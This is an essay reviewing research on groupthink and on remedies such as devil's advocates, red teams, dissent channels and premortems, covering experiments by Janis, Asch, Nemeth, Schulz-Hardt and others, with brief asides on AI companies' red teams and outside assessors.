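# Devil's advocates, red teams and dissent channels as remedies for insular decision groups

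## How closed groups go wrong and what the remedies are meant to do

A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against the plan a group favours, whatever he or she believes. This is the best-known formal procedure for bringing disagreement into the decisions of small groups. Others include red teams, which attack an organisation's plans, dissent channels, through which staff can send objections to their leaders, and review by outsiders. Governments, armies, churches and companies have adopted these procedures to protect against insular groups, which are small decision groups whose members share beliefs and sources of information and hear little from people who disagree. Such a group can be confident and wrong even when its members are able and experienced. That matters wherever a few people decide for many, whether in a cabinet, on a company board or in the handful of firms that build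 the most capable AI systems.

### Groupthink

The most famous account of how insular groups fail is the theory of "groupthink", which the American psychologist Irving Janis set out in a 1971 magazine article, expanded into a book in 1972 and revised in 1982. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the article, Janis used the word for what happens when a close-knit group wants agreement so much that its members stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He developed the theory after puzzling over the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles. President Kennedy's advisers were among the most gifted people in American government, yet they let through a plan that rested on several false assumptions about Castro's forces.

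Janis developed the theory from that case and three other American failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the push into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation of the Vietnam War from 1964 to 1967 (Esser, 1998, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*). He contrasted these with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The 1982 edition added the Watergate cover-up.

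Janis thought that members kept quiet mainly because they stopped having doubts, not because they were afraid. People who feel accepted by a group have less reason to fear punishment for speaking up, but they also come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. He described eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and think of opponents as evil or stupid. They press doubters to conform, censor themselves, mistake silence for consent, and act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

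Janis then made nine recommendations. Leaders should hold back their own preferences at the start and ask every member to voice criticisms. Separate groups should work on the same question under different chairmen, outside experts should attend and challenge the core members, and at least one member should play devil's advocate whenever the group weighs its options. After a preliminary agreement, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting where everyone voices any remaining doubts before the choice becomes final. Janis admitted that these measures could prolong debate when a crisis leaves no time, hurt feelings and increase the risk of leaks.

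### How the theory has fared

Groupthink entered textbooks and dictionaries long before researchers had tested it much. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. None supported the full chain from causes through symptoms to defective decisions.

Janis treated cohesion, the closeness of the group, as the main cause of groupthink, but it had weak effects or none in the laboratory studies that Esser reviewed. In three of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than others did. The evidence that the leader's conduct matters is stronger. Groups whose leaders pushed a solution generally mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer options. In one of these experiments, which Carrie Leana ran in 1985, groups accepted the directive leader's solution although their members privately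 agreed with it less, which looks more like ordinary compliance than the sincere conversion Janis had in mind. Still, directive leaders mostly harm the discussion. Turner and Pratkanis note that few experimenters have found the poor final decisions that are supposed to characterize groupthink.

*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) is even more critical of the model. It cites a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions. The results supported two of them and were significant in the opposite direction for seven.

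Historical research has given Janis more support. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored accounts of ten decisions against profiles of groupthink and of careful decision-making, and their scores matched Janis's sorting of the original seven cases. They too found that cohesion did not predict groupthink, but faults in a group's structure and procedure did. However, they were scoring books whose authors knew how each decision had turned out, and a historian who knows that an invasion failed will notice when people stayed silent in the meetings before it.

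A defender of Janis can fairly object that laboratory studies of students don't reproduce the conditions a war cabinet faces. Janis meant the theory for decisions under severe stress, and wanted the label used only when nearly all the symptoms were present. But these restrictions make the theory very hard to test, and most people who use the term ignore them anyway. They find a fiasco, look for symptoms and find some. As Aldag points out, if groupthink means whatever goes on in a group before a bad outcome, then every bad outcome confirms it. It seems best to treat groupthink as the name of a reasonable worry. The remedies may still work, as Aldag allows, but they need to be tested separately.

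### Conformity, polarisation and escalation

Several narrower effects have much better support than the theory that combines them. One is conformity, the tendency to go along with a majority against one's own judgment. In the classic experiment, described in Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), a student sat with a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students under pressure went along with the error in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never yielded. Three opponents swayed students about as much as fifteen did.

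The effect persisted in a Swiss replication with 210 participants, which Franzen and Mader reported in *The power of social influence* (2023). The error rate was 33%, and paying people for correct answers lowered it to 25%. On political statements, 38% of responses conformed.

The most important finding for the remedies is that a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity. When Asch gave the student one truthful partner, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Errors also dropped, to 9%, when the dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's choice. So an objector can apparently help even when wrong, by making it easier for others to report what they see. However, Asch's students could see the correct answer on the card in front of them. Flaws in a war plan or a product launch are rarely so visible, and making it easier to speak up does not help people who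 have not noticed them.

Discussion can also move a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect called group polarisation. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, called it a striking empirical regularity. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions in like-minded groups, with liberals meeting in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, cite similar shifts among jurors and judges.

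Groups do not always polarise, though. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 Deliberative Polls and found no routine polarisation and, if anything, a slight tendency towards moderation. Deliberative Polls bring together random samples of citizens and give them balanced briefing papers and moderators. An insular group has none of these, so the Colorado result is probably the better guide to how it will behave. The contrast suggests that who belongs to a group and what they have read can matter as much as anyone's willingness to object.

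Escalation of commitment is the habit of putting more into a failing course because of what has already gone into it. In Janis's account of Vietnam, some of President Johnson's advisers predicted in the autumn of 1964 that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to negotiate. When someone asked what would happen if it did not, the answer was that another four weeks would do it. After each later setback, the group agreed that slightly more effort would prove the policy right. People in the American space programme coined the term "go fever" for a related pressure after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. Having to answer for a decision does not necessarily help, because people bound by past commitments often spend their time justifying them, a pattern that Bang and Frith call defensive bolstering. An objection is therefore more useful before a group has committed itself than after.

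### The hidden profile

A group can go wrong even when nobody is afraid, stubborn or disloyal, simply because of who knows what. Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when its best answer appears only once members pool facts that each of them holds alone. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, give an example with three judges and two candidates for a job. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses. Candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. The facts are spread like this:

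| | Known to all three judges | Known only to judge 1 | Known only to judge 2 | Known only to judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Weaknesses of A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Strengths of B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weaknesses of B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose every fact counts for one point. Each of the three judges knows two strengths and three weaknesses of A, a score of −1, and three strengths and two weaknesses of B, a score of +1. All three prefer B before the discussion and would vote for it unanimously. On the full set of facts, A scores +3 and B scores −3. If the judges discuss only the facts they all know, they will hear three points against A and three in favour of B, and B will look better than it did to any of them alone.

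A judge must hear at least three of the eight facts known only to the other two judges before switching from B to A. If judge 1 acts as devil's advocate against B and reports the two weaknesses that nobody else knows, the other judges' score for B falls from +1 to −1, which only ties it with A. If judge 1 also reports A's two hidden strengths, A's score rises to +1 and the others switch. In this example, criticising the favourite is not quite enough, and someone also has to argue for the alternative.

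Groups do badly when the facts they need are scattered among their members, a situation called a hidden profile. In Garold Stasser and William Titus's founding 1985 experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were scattered, as Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) recount in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. A later meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Differing preferences don't fully explain these failures, because most groups in the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* still picked the inferior option even though members had the same preferences and were paid for good choices.

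Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe two ways in which group discussion fails. Members often begin by comparing preferences and bargaining over them, so they never discuss the facts. When they do exchange facts, they mention shared ones more often, because more people can bring them up, and they favour facts that support what they already prefer. Repetition also distorts judgement. Fiedler and colleagues played recorded descriptions of four would-be flatmates to people sitting alone. Without repetitions, listeners rated one candidate with six good points and two bad ones at about 60 out of 100, and another with three of each at about 46. When the experimenters repeated the weaker candidate's good points and the stronger one's bad points, listeners rated the weaker candidate higher, 60 to 55, even after an explicit warning to disregard repetitions.

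Groups of AI language models have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) describes a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks that Li, Naito and Shirado built for such groups in 2025. The paper concludes that adding models or rounds of discussion does not guarantee a better answer.

### The remedies

The term "devil's advocate" began as a nickname for the Promoter of the Faith, a Catholic Church official who, from the late sixteenth century, had to argue against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II's 1983 reform kept the office but removed most of its adversarial function, and the Promoter now chiefly presides over the theologians who assess a case. In secular use, the advocate is usually a group member who takes the role for one meeting. The role lets its holder say unwelcome things, but it also gives everyone else a reason to discount them. In *Creating contrarian teams*, a 2015 book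 extract, Sunstein and Hastie judge that assigned advocates help much less than authentic dissent, meaning disagreement by someone who actually holds the minority view.

In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup argues for the plan and another argues for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions, so the group has to compare two worked-out options instead of only criticizing one. In a premortem, members assume that their plan has already failed and list the reasons. Because finding fault is the assignment, nobody has to declare against the plan to do it.

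A decision red team is a group charged with attacking an organisation's plans or judgments. Sunstein and Hastie distinguish teams that play the enemy in a simulated mission from teams that build the strongest case against a proposal. AI developers also use "red team" for a group that tries to make a model produce harmful outputs, such as instructions for a weapon. The results may inform a decision to release the model, but the testers may have no say on whether the deadline is sensible or the safety threshold is right, so a company that employs hundreds of them may still have nobody assigned to challenge its plans.

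A dissent channel is a formal route by which staff send disagreement to senior leaders outside the normal chain of command. Some channels are reporting mechanisms, which only ensure that leaders receive the objection. A resolution mechanism also requires someone to investigate it and rule on it. Outside review puts the decision or its evidence before people who do not work for the group. Its newest form is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside an AI company.

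### The three-step test

These procedures differ greatly, but the same test applies to each. A remedy has to produce a sound objection, get it to the people who decide, and change what they do. It can fail at any of these steps, and fixing one does not fix the others.

In Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs, the invasion plan had several good critics, but their objections either did not reach the group or were not discussed there. More critics would therefore not have rescued the decision. Three officials outside the inner circle, Chester Bowles, Edward Murrow and Roger Hilsman, took strong objections to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who did not pass them on. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, put his objections in a memorandum to the president but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a birthday party and advised him not to push the matter, since the president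 had decided. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the plan to the policy-makers at the president's invitation, but when he finished, the president moved to the next item without asking for reactions.

The third step needs some care, because leaders who hear an objection, examine it and reject it for good reasons have not misused the procedure. An objection can also change a decision without stopping it, by adding a safeguard or a delay. But an objection that changes a decision is not always a success, since a persuasive critic who is wrong can leave a group worse off than if no one had objected.

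### What each kind of evidence can establish

Controlled experiments provide the best evidence on cause. The experimenter randomly chooses which groups get a critic, knows the right answer in advance and can count how many groups find it. The participants are mostly students or strangers who meet for an hour, with no careers at stake and no past decision to defend. Experiments therefore provide the most evidence about the first step and little about the second, since laboratory groups seldom include a senior official, such as a secretary of state, who can shelve an objection.

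Case studies cover what experiments miss, because memoirs and minutes can trace an objection from its author to the leader and sometimes to the decision. But they cannot show how the same decision would have gone without the remedy. Kennedy had his brother Robert act as devil's advocate in the Cuban missile crisis, which ended well, but much else had changed since the Bay of Pigs. Researchers also disagree about what happened in the same case. When Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989, he split the missile crisis into two decisions and classed the first, the quick agreement on a military response, as groupthink. A case like the 1976 Team B exercise, in which outsiders challenged American intelligence estimates of Soviet strength, can show how a remedy might work or fail, but not how often it does.

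The records of standing institutions come closer to showing how often these remedies work. They can show how many people used a procedure, whether anyone replied, how long it took and what became of the objectors. Because institutions rarely change one thing at a time, the effect of a remedy is hard to isolate. John Paul II canonised far more saints than earlier modern popes, but the 1983 reform that weakened the devil's advocate also simplified the whole procedure, and the pope wanted more saints. Records also leave out objections that people never filed and bad plans that they quietly dropped because they expected a critic to object.

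## Experiments with assigned critics and with people who really disagree

In experiments by psychologists and management researchers, groups with an assigned devil's advocate usually make better decisions than groups that simply discuss the matter. In other experiments, assigned critics usually do worse than people who really disagree. The popular claim that playing devil's advocate "doesn't work" comes from this second set of experiments, but people often repeat it as if assigned critics had been compared with no critic at all.

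### Assigned critics against ordinary discussion

The early experiments came out of corporate planning, where managers traditionally chose a strategy after staff experts had analysed the problem and proposed a solution. Researchers wanted to know whether managers would choose better if they also received a devil's advocate's critique of the proposal or, in dialectical inquiry, a rival proposal. In a 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants read about a company, received one of these treatments on paper or on videotape, and produced their own strategies and recommendations. Because the devil's advocate was a text or a recording, nobody had to contradict a colleague or had the chance to change the critic's mind.

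This research produced conflicting results. Schweiger and Finger (1984) pointed out that much of it used a forecasting task, in which people learn from repeated trials to predict an outcome from several imperfect cues. Their own data suggested that the order in which people saw the material could affect the result. They also questioned how earlier experimenters had put the two methods into practice.

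In 1990 Charles Schwenk statistically combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, similarly report that in earlier research both methods improved performance compared with relying on the experts alone. But the finding De Dreu and Weingart describe is about individuals, and a critique that helps one reader may lose its effect when five people discuss it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1996 review by Katzenstein, along with Schwenk's, as evidence that these methods improve group decisions, while Collins, in the teaching text *Improving deliberation*, cites Katzenstein's review as showing that the evidence is mixed.

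The best-known test with real groups is an experiment that David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published in 1986. Groups worked on a business strategy case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members talk until they reach a decision they can all accept. The case had no correct answer, so judges rated the groups' work. Both adversarial methods received higher ratings than consensus for recommendations and assumptions, and dialectical inquiry received higher ratings than devil's advocacy for assumptions.

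In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared what each group produced with the average of what its members could do alone. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their own average member, but consensus groups did not. If a committee only matches its average member, the organisation could expect the same result from one member picked at random, without holding a meeting.

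None of this shows that an advocate helps with a hidden profile. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) said they knew of no earlier study that had tested this. They gave each team member a clue that the team needed to find the best option. Teams that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely. This is the most useful result in favour of assigned critics, because the task had a superior answer and the study measured whether teams chose well. The researchers warn, however, that similar experiments suggest a smaller benefit when the profile is more deeply hidden. That fits the example of the three judges, where attacking only the favourite produced just a tie.

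### The trade-off between quality and acceptance

In the 1986 study, members of the groups that argued were less satisfied with their group, less willing to keep working with it and less ready to accept its decision than members of the consensus groups. Waddell and colleagues found more affective conflict in their advocacy teams, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the problem. They worried that a team might choose the best solution and then have trouble carrying it out.

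How much this matters depends on the decision. If the same people must spend two years carrying out a strategy, their commitment could easily be worth more than a modest improvement in the plan. If they only have to decide whether to go ahead tomorrow or wait, bad feeling afterwards does little harm to that decision, although it may discourage the next critic.

Groups would benefit from having the useful arguments without the personal ones. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) examined two samples of top management teams and found that conflict had consistent but contradictory effects on decision quality, consensus and members' acceptance. The study explained this by separating functional conflict, which is about the decision, from dysfunctional conflict, which is about the people. In practice the two are hard to keep apart.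 De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. This is only a correlation, and teams in trouble probably argue more, but it gives reason to doubt that people will enjoy an argument just because it is about the work.

Waddell and colleagues recommend devil's advocacy only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking and constructive conflict. This restriction is a sensible way to avoid quarrels, but insular groups are unlikely to have such norms, so the teams that could use the method most comfortably may need it least.

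### Assigned critics against real dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist who spent years studying how minorities influence juries and other groups, had long doubted that anyone could imitate a dissenter. She began testing this in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley, and describes the work in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In Nemeth's first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing one of eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000. Nemeth had chosen a case in which everyone favoured a low award, and all the participants started below $150,000. The messages they then read were scripted. Two of the supposed other members always agreed with the participant. The third,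 person B, either agreed as well or argued for a high award. In some of the groups where B argued for a high award, B appeared to believe in it. In others, the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's arguments were the same.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers recorded whether each thought was the participant's own and which side it favoured. People who had faced authentic dissent had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced consideration to both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position than those who had faced the real dissenter, an effect researchers call bolstering. Authentic dissent also produced more direct change in attitudes, according to the study's abstract, which is reprinted in the blog post *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision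 making?*

Bolstering would be a serious side effect, because a leader could be more confident after hearing a devil's advocate and tell everyone that the plan had survived criticism. But the experiment measured lists of thoughts. The case had no correct award, so someone who thought of extra arguments for a low one was not necessarily further from the truth. Also, Nemeth describes the extra bolstering by comparison with people who had faced a real dissenter. People who hear no dissent might bolster their own position just as much, in which case the advocate failed to help but did no harm.

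Person B may have been an unconvincing advocate because nobody knew what B really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tried three kinds of advocate. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed in dissenting comments from a script. The group either did not know the advocate's own opinion, knew that the advocate agreed with the majority, or knew that the advocate believed the dissenting comments. For comparison, an authentic dissenter made the same comments without being assigned the role.

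After the discussion, the participants wrote down as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones by a measure that combined number and quality. The three kinds of advocate did not differ from one another on any measure. Most people had expected the sincere advocate to do about as well as the dissenter, since the only difference was that someone had asked the advocate to dissent. Every condition that Nemeth describes included a critic, so the experiment compares kinds of critic but does not show whether a group with an advocate does better than a group with no critic. The participants also wrote their solutions individually, and no group had to choose one and live with the consequences.

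Assigned critics also did worse than real dissenters in a study whose participants were closer to the people who sit on real committees. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers examined whether groups searched mainly for information that supported what they already preferred. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Groups that search more evenly have a better chance of discovering a mistake, but the study still measured the search and not the decision.

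Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) used the same kind of design to study escalation of commitment, and their result was more encouraging for advocates. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, they asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then used the answers to form groups of three that either agreed or disagreed. The groups made a series of allocations, with or without a member playing devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. The role therefore seems to have made disagreement more useful, though it did not substitute for it. Perhaps it gave people permission to keep objecting after the first decision, when a minority would normally let the matter drop. However, putting less money into a losing option is not always the right decision, and Greitemeyer and colleagues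 discuss whether the behaviour was rational.

### When disagreement leads to the right answer

A 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether dissent improves decisions, using a task with a correct answer and groups that differed in how much their members disagreed. The 447 students worked in groups of three, each acting as an airline's selection committee that had to hire one of four pilots. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But every member received a sheet with only some of these facts, on which the best candidate had three strengths and three weaknesses and each rival had four strengths and two weaknesses. In pretests, 87% of people with all the facts chose the best candidate, compared with 11% of people with one of these partial sheets.

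The experimenters asked each student for a preference and then built the groups from the answers. They analyzed 135 groups. Comparison groups received all the facts from the start.

| What the members preferred before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Comparison groups in which everyone had all the facts | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
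| Two preferred one wrong candidate and the third another | 28% |
| Each preferred a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate and the third the best one | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong candidates and the third the best one | 59% |

Of the 28 groups whose members all initially favored the same wrong pilot, 2 chose the best one, compared with 12 of the 46 groups whose members initially favored different wrong pilots. So disagreement can help a group reach an answer that nobody in it supported at the start. The difference is about 19 percentage points, but with so few groups, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 35 points. Three quarters of the disagreeing groups still chose the wrong pilot.

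A member who favoured the best candidate helped far more, and 26 of the 42 groups with such a member succeeded. These members had no more facts than anyone else and could not prove their case from their own sheets. A lone supporter facing two people who agreed with each other would never have won if groups simply followed the majority, and would have won one time in three if the chance of winning were proportional to the number of supporters.

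Videotapes of the discussions suggest how this happened. Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while unanimous groups talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Members of one unanimous group told each other whom they preferred, found that they agreed, and stopped without mentioning any facts. Disagreement also made groups somewhat less inclined to keep repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported the speaker's preference. According to the statistical analysis, these changes led to more discussion of the best candidate, which accounted for the better decisions.

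No group in the experiment had a devil's advocate. The experiment shows the value of real disagreement over unanimity, but an assigned critic in a unanimous group might have produced much of the same discussion, or none of it. The experimenters also couldn't randomly assign which students would prefer the best candidate, so those who saw that candidate's merits despite a misleading sheet may have differed from the rest in other ways that helped their groups.

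Earlier attempts were less successful. In their original 1985 experiment, Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving members facts that favored different options. Only 12% of those groups found the best option, compared with 24% of groups whose members all had facts favoring the same wrong option. A later calculation showed that at most 15 of 57 groups had the intended preferences, so the experiment was a weak test of disagreement. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and colleagues, half of the groups in which all three members disagreed solved the problem, compared with 5% of groups with a single dissenter and none of the unanimous groups. But the task had only three options, so when all three members disagreed, one of them had to be right.

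Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, used a modified version of the pilot task with 30 groups of three people who already knew each other. Half of the groups received facts that should have led to disagreement and half did not. Some groups first trained on a jigsaw puzzle designed to show why a person should share unusual pieces or give up a favourite solution, and then heard how the lesson applied to group decisions. Overall, disagreement had no clear effect on decision quality. Among the groups without training, those that disagreed did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only five groups in each combination of conditions, the study could easily have missed a real effect, so it does little to confirm or refute the 2006 result.

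Klocke also found that disagreement made members push facts that supported their own candidate, the opposite of what Schulz-Hardt and colleagues observed. Klocke suggests that members in the new study behaved more like advocates because their sheets had been made to favour different candidates, which gave them stronger preferences. Even so, the groups heard the case for several candidates, and individual members became less biased in how they judged the facts. The training led groups to bring up more facts but did not improve their decisions. Good decisions correlated with members' willingness to take unfamiliar and unwelcome facts seriously, not with the number of facts mentioned. A chairman may therefore need to make sure that members take such facts seriously, as well as mention them.

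### Why a real dissenter might do more

The design of Nemeth's second experiment rules out several explanations for the difference between authentic dissent and role-play. The sincere advocate and the authentic dissenter had the same opinion, and the group knew it. They used the same words, so neither had better arguments or private information, and both persisted for eight rounds. The remaining difference was that the advocate had been assigned the role.

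Nemeth thinks that assigning someone to disagree changes how people respond. Someone who chooses to disagree shows courage and conviction, which can make the others consider that they may be wrong, whereas an assigned critic is playing a part, even if they happen to believe what they say. The others also can't hope to change a role-player's position, so they have less reason to engage with the argument. The experiment showed that the same words can have less effect when they come from an assigned critic, but it did not distinguish between these plausible explanations.

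Sunstein and Hastie point out that a devil's advocate, unlike a genuine dissenter, has little to gain from challenging the dominant view with any zeal, and so may let the consensus win. Nemeth's experiments removed this difference by scripting both roles with the same words, which made the advocate exactly as persistent as the dissenter. So her experiments may even overstate how well devil's advocates work in ordinary meetings, where a colleague assigned the role would probably give up sooner.

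People often disagree because they know something their colleagues don't, and an advocate chosen from the majority may have nothing new to report. Two hidden-profile studies from the late 1990s found that a minority member who had all the facts could help a group, but it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the disagreement and how much from the extra knowledge. The 2006 pilot experiment avoided this problem by giving dissenters the same number of facts as everyone else. Their success suggests that a dissenter doesn't have to be better informed to be useful. It also suggests that an assigned advocate could be useful when facts are scattered across a group, because the role gives that person a reason to mention whatever they alone know against the favourite. This may be why advocacy worked in the study by Waddell and colleagues, while Nemeth's scripted advocates, who had nothing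 to reveal, achieved so little.

The other possible explanation is confidence, which Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey identified as an important link between disagreement and the search for information. If a colleague considered the same question and reached a different answer, that is evidence that the question is harder than it seemed, whereas objections raised on request are not, since a competent person can find objections to anything. If this is right, people have some reason to discount a devil's advocate, although they should still check whether the objections are true.

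### Does devil's advocacy "not work"?

In the interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Ilaria Schlitz introduces Nemeth's research as an explanation of why playing devil's advocate doesn't work. The experiments support this quite well if it means that role-played dissent is a weak imitation of real dissent. Nemeth's two studies and the one with employees and managers used different tasks and measures, and all three found authentic disagreement more effective.

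The evidence suggests that groups can benefit from a devil's advocate. Groups in the 1986 strategy experiment and teams in the 2013 hidden-profile experiment did better with adversarial methods than with consensus or free discussion. The studies that favour authentic dissent do not contradict these results, because they addressed a different question and measured different things. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey looked at which information groups wanted. Both matter, but more original thinking can lead to a worse choice, and a group can search even-handedly and then ignore what it found.

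None of these studies compared groups with no critic, an assigned critic and a real dissenter on the same task with a correct answer. The most likely result is that groups with a real dissenter would do best and groups with no critic worst, but this is an inference from separate experiments with different tasks. The size of the difference between an assigned critic and no critic is especially uncertain, and that difference is the one that matters to a leader whose advisers all agree.

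A leader cannot order somebody to disagree sincerely. It may be possible to appoint people who already hold different views, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend this for committees formed to make a particular decision. But a management board makes many decisions over several years, and nobody can replace its members each time they agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that groups like this need substitutes for authentic dissent.

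Nemeth allows that a sufficiently demanding exercise might come close to real dissent. She told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm where, after deciding to buy a stock, people spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about them. She called it "like a clone of authentic dissent". This is one anecdote, and Nemeth presents no evidence on the firm's returns, but it suggests that she objects mainly to casual role-play. A person who spends days building a case may even come to believe it, and may find facts that no one has considered.

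Other substitutes involve the whole group. Klocke lists four that had improved decisions in earlier hidden-profile experiments: having a group first criticise a proposal that nearly all its members disliked, so that criticism became normal; prompting members to think about how events might have turned out differently; telling everyone which member was the expert on what; and making the group rank all the options instead of naming a favourite. Ranking helped only groups that met face to face. Sunstein and Hastie also prefer giving experts roles that reflect their different knowledge over appointing artificial dissenters. Experts in these roles don't have to pretend, and can share private information without attacking anyone's plan. Many other interventions, including Klocke's own, have failed in these tasks, so it would be unwise to expect much from a new one before testing it.

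### Students, strangers and single sessions

Most of these results come from people who had little reason to care about the decision. The students in the 2006 pilot experiment received nine euros each, spent about 100 minutes in the laboratory and could win a voucher for a music CD if their group was right.

Some researchers tried to get closer to working life. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey used employees and managers, and Klocke used people who knew each other. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed fast-advancing middle managers who worked on strategic planning, in a laboratory study over time. That is a better basis for advice to companies than a single session with undergraduates, although even these managers were not deciding the future of their own employer.

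The experimental conditions were also unusually favorable to dissenters. The instructions in the pilot experiment stated that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member had unique information, so a student who disagreed with the other two had good reason to keep talking, and the others had good reason to listen. Few boards get such instructions. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time, whereas a lone student helped the right candidate win in 62% of groups. Juries and student committees differ in many respects, but a dissenter who is right about a war or an investment usually can't assure everyone that a correct answer exists, let alone that the group has the facts to find it.

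Most importantly, these studies provide very little evidence on how to get a frightened or junior person to object. Nemeth's accomplices typed their objections from a script, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that members of real groups often withhold opposing views.

Whether people lose status by objecting may depend on the status they start with. Youngreen (2010), in *Status Change and the Presentation of Minority Perspectives*, expected people to lose status in a group when they presented minority views. In the experiment, only people who began in higher-status positions did, while lower-status members unexpectedly gained. If the result holds elsewhere, the senior colleagues whose objections would carry the most weight also risk losing the most standing by objecting. The experiment measured relative standing within a problem-solving group, not how managers assess their staff, so it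 would be rash to promise junior staff that dissent will improve their position.

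## Premortems in experiments and in real projects

The premortem is for people who have doubts about a plan but would rather not be the ones to raise them. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, devised it for project teams, and it spread widely after he described it in a short 2007 magazine article. There is decent evidence that people who do a premortem list more risks and become less confident in their plans. There is much less evidence that they change those plans, and hardly any that their projects turn out better.

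### The procedure

Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) describes an exercise that begins after the team has been briefed on the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Over the next few minutes, each person independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally leave out as impolitic. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round the table until all the reasons are recorded. The project manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

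Klein's earlier version, from a 2003 book, was more theatrical and more specific about follow-up. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* summarizes it. In a first meeting of about an hour, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members are no longer speaking to each other. Everyone has three minutes to write. The team addresses its two or three greatest concerns straight away, schedules another meeting for the rest, and reviews the list every three or four months. A busy team can easily skip the later steps and be left with only a list.

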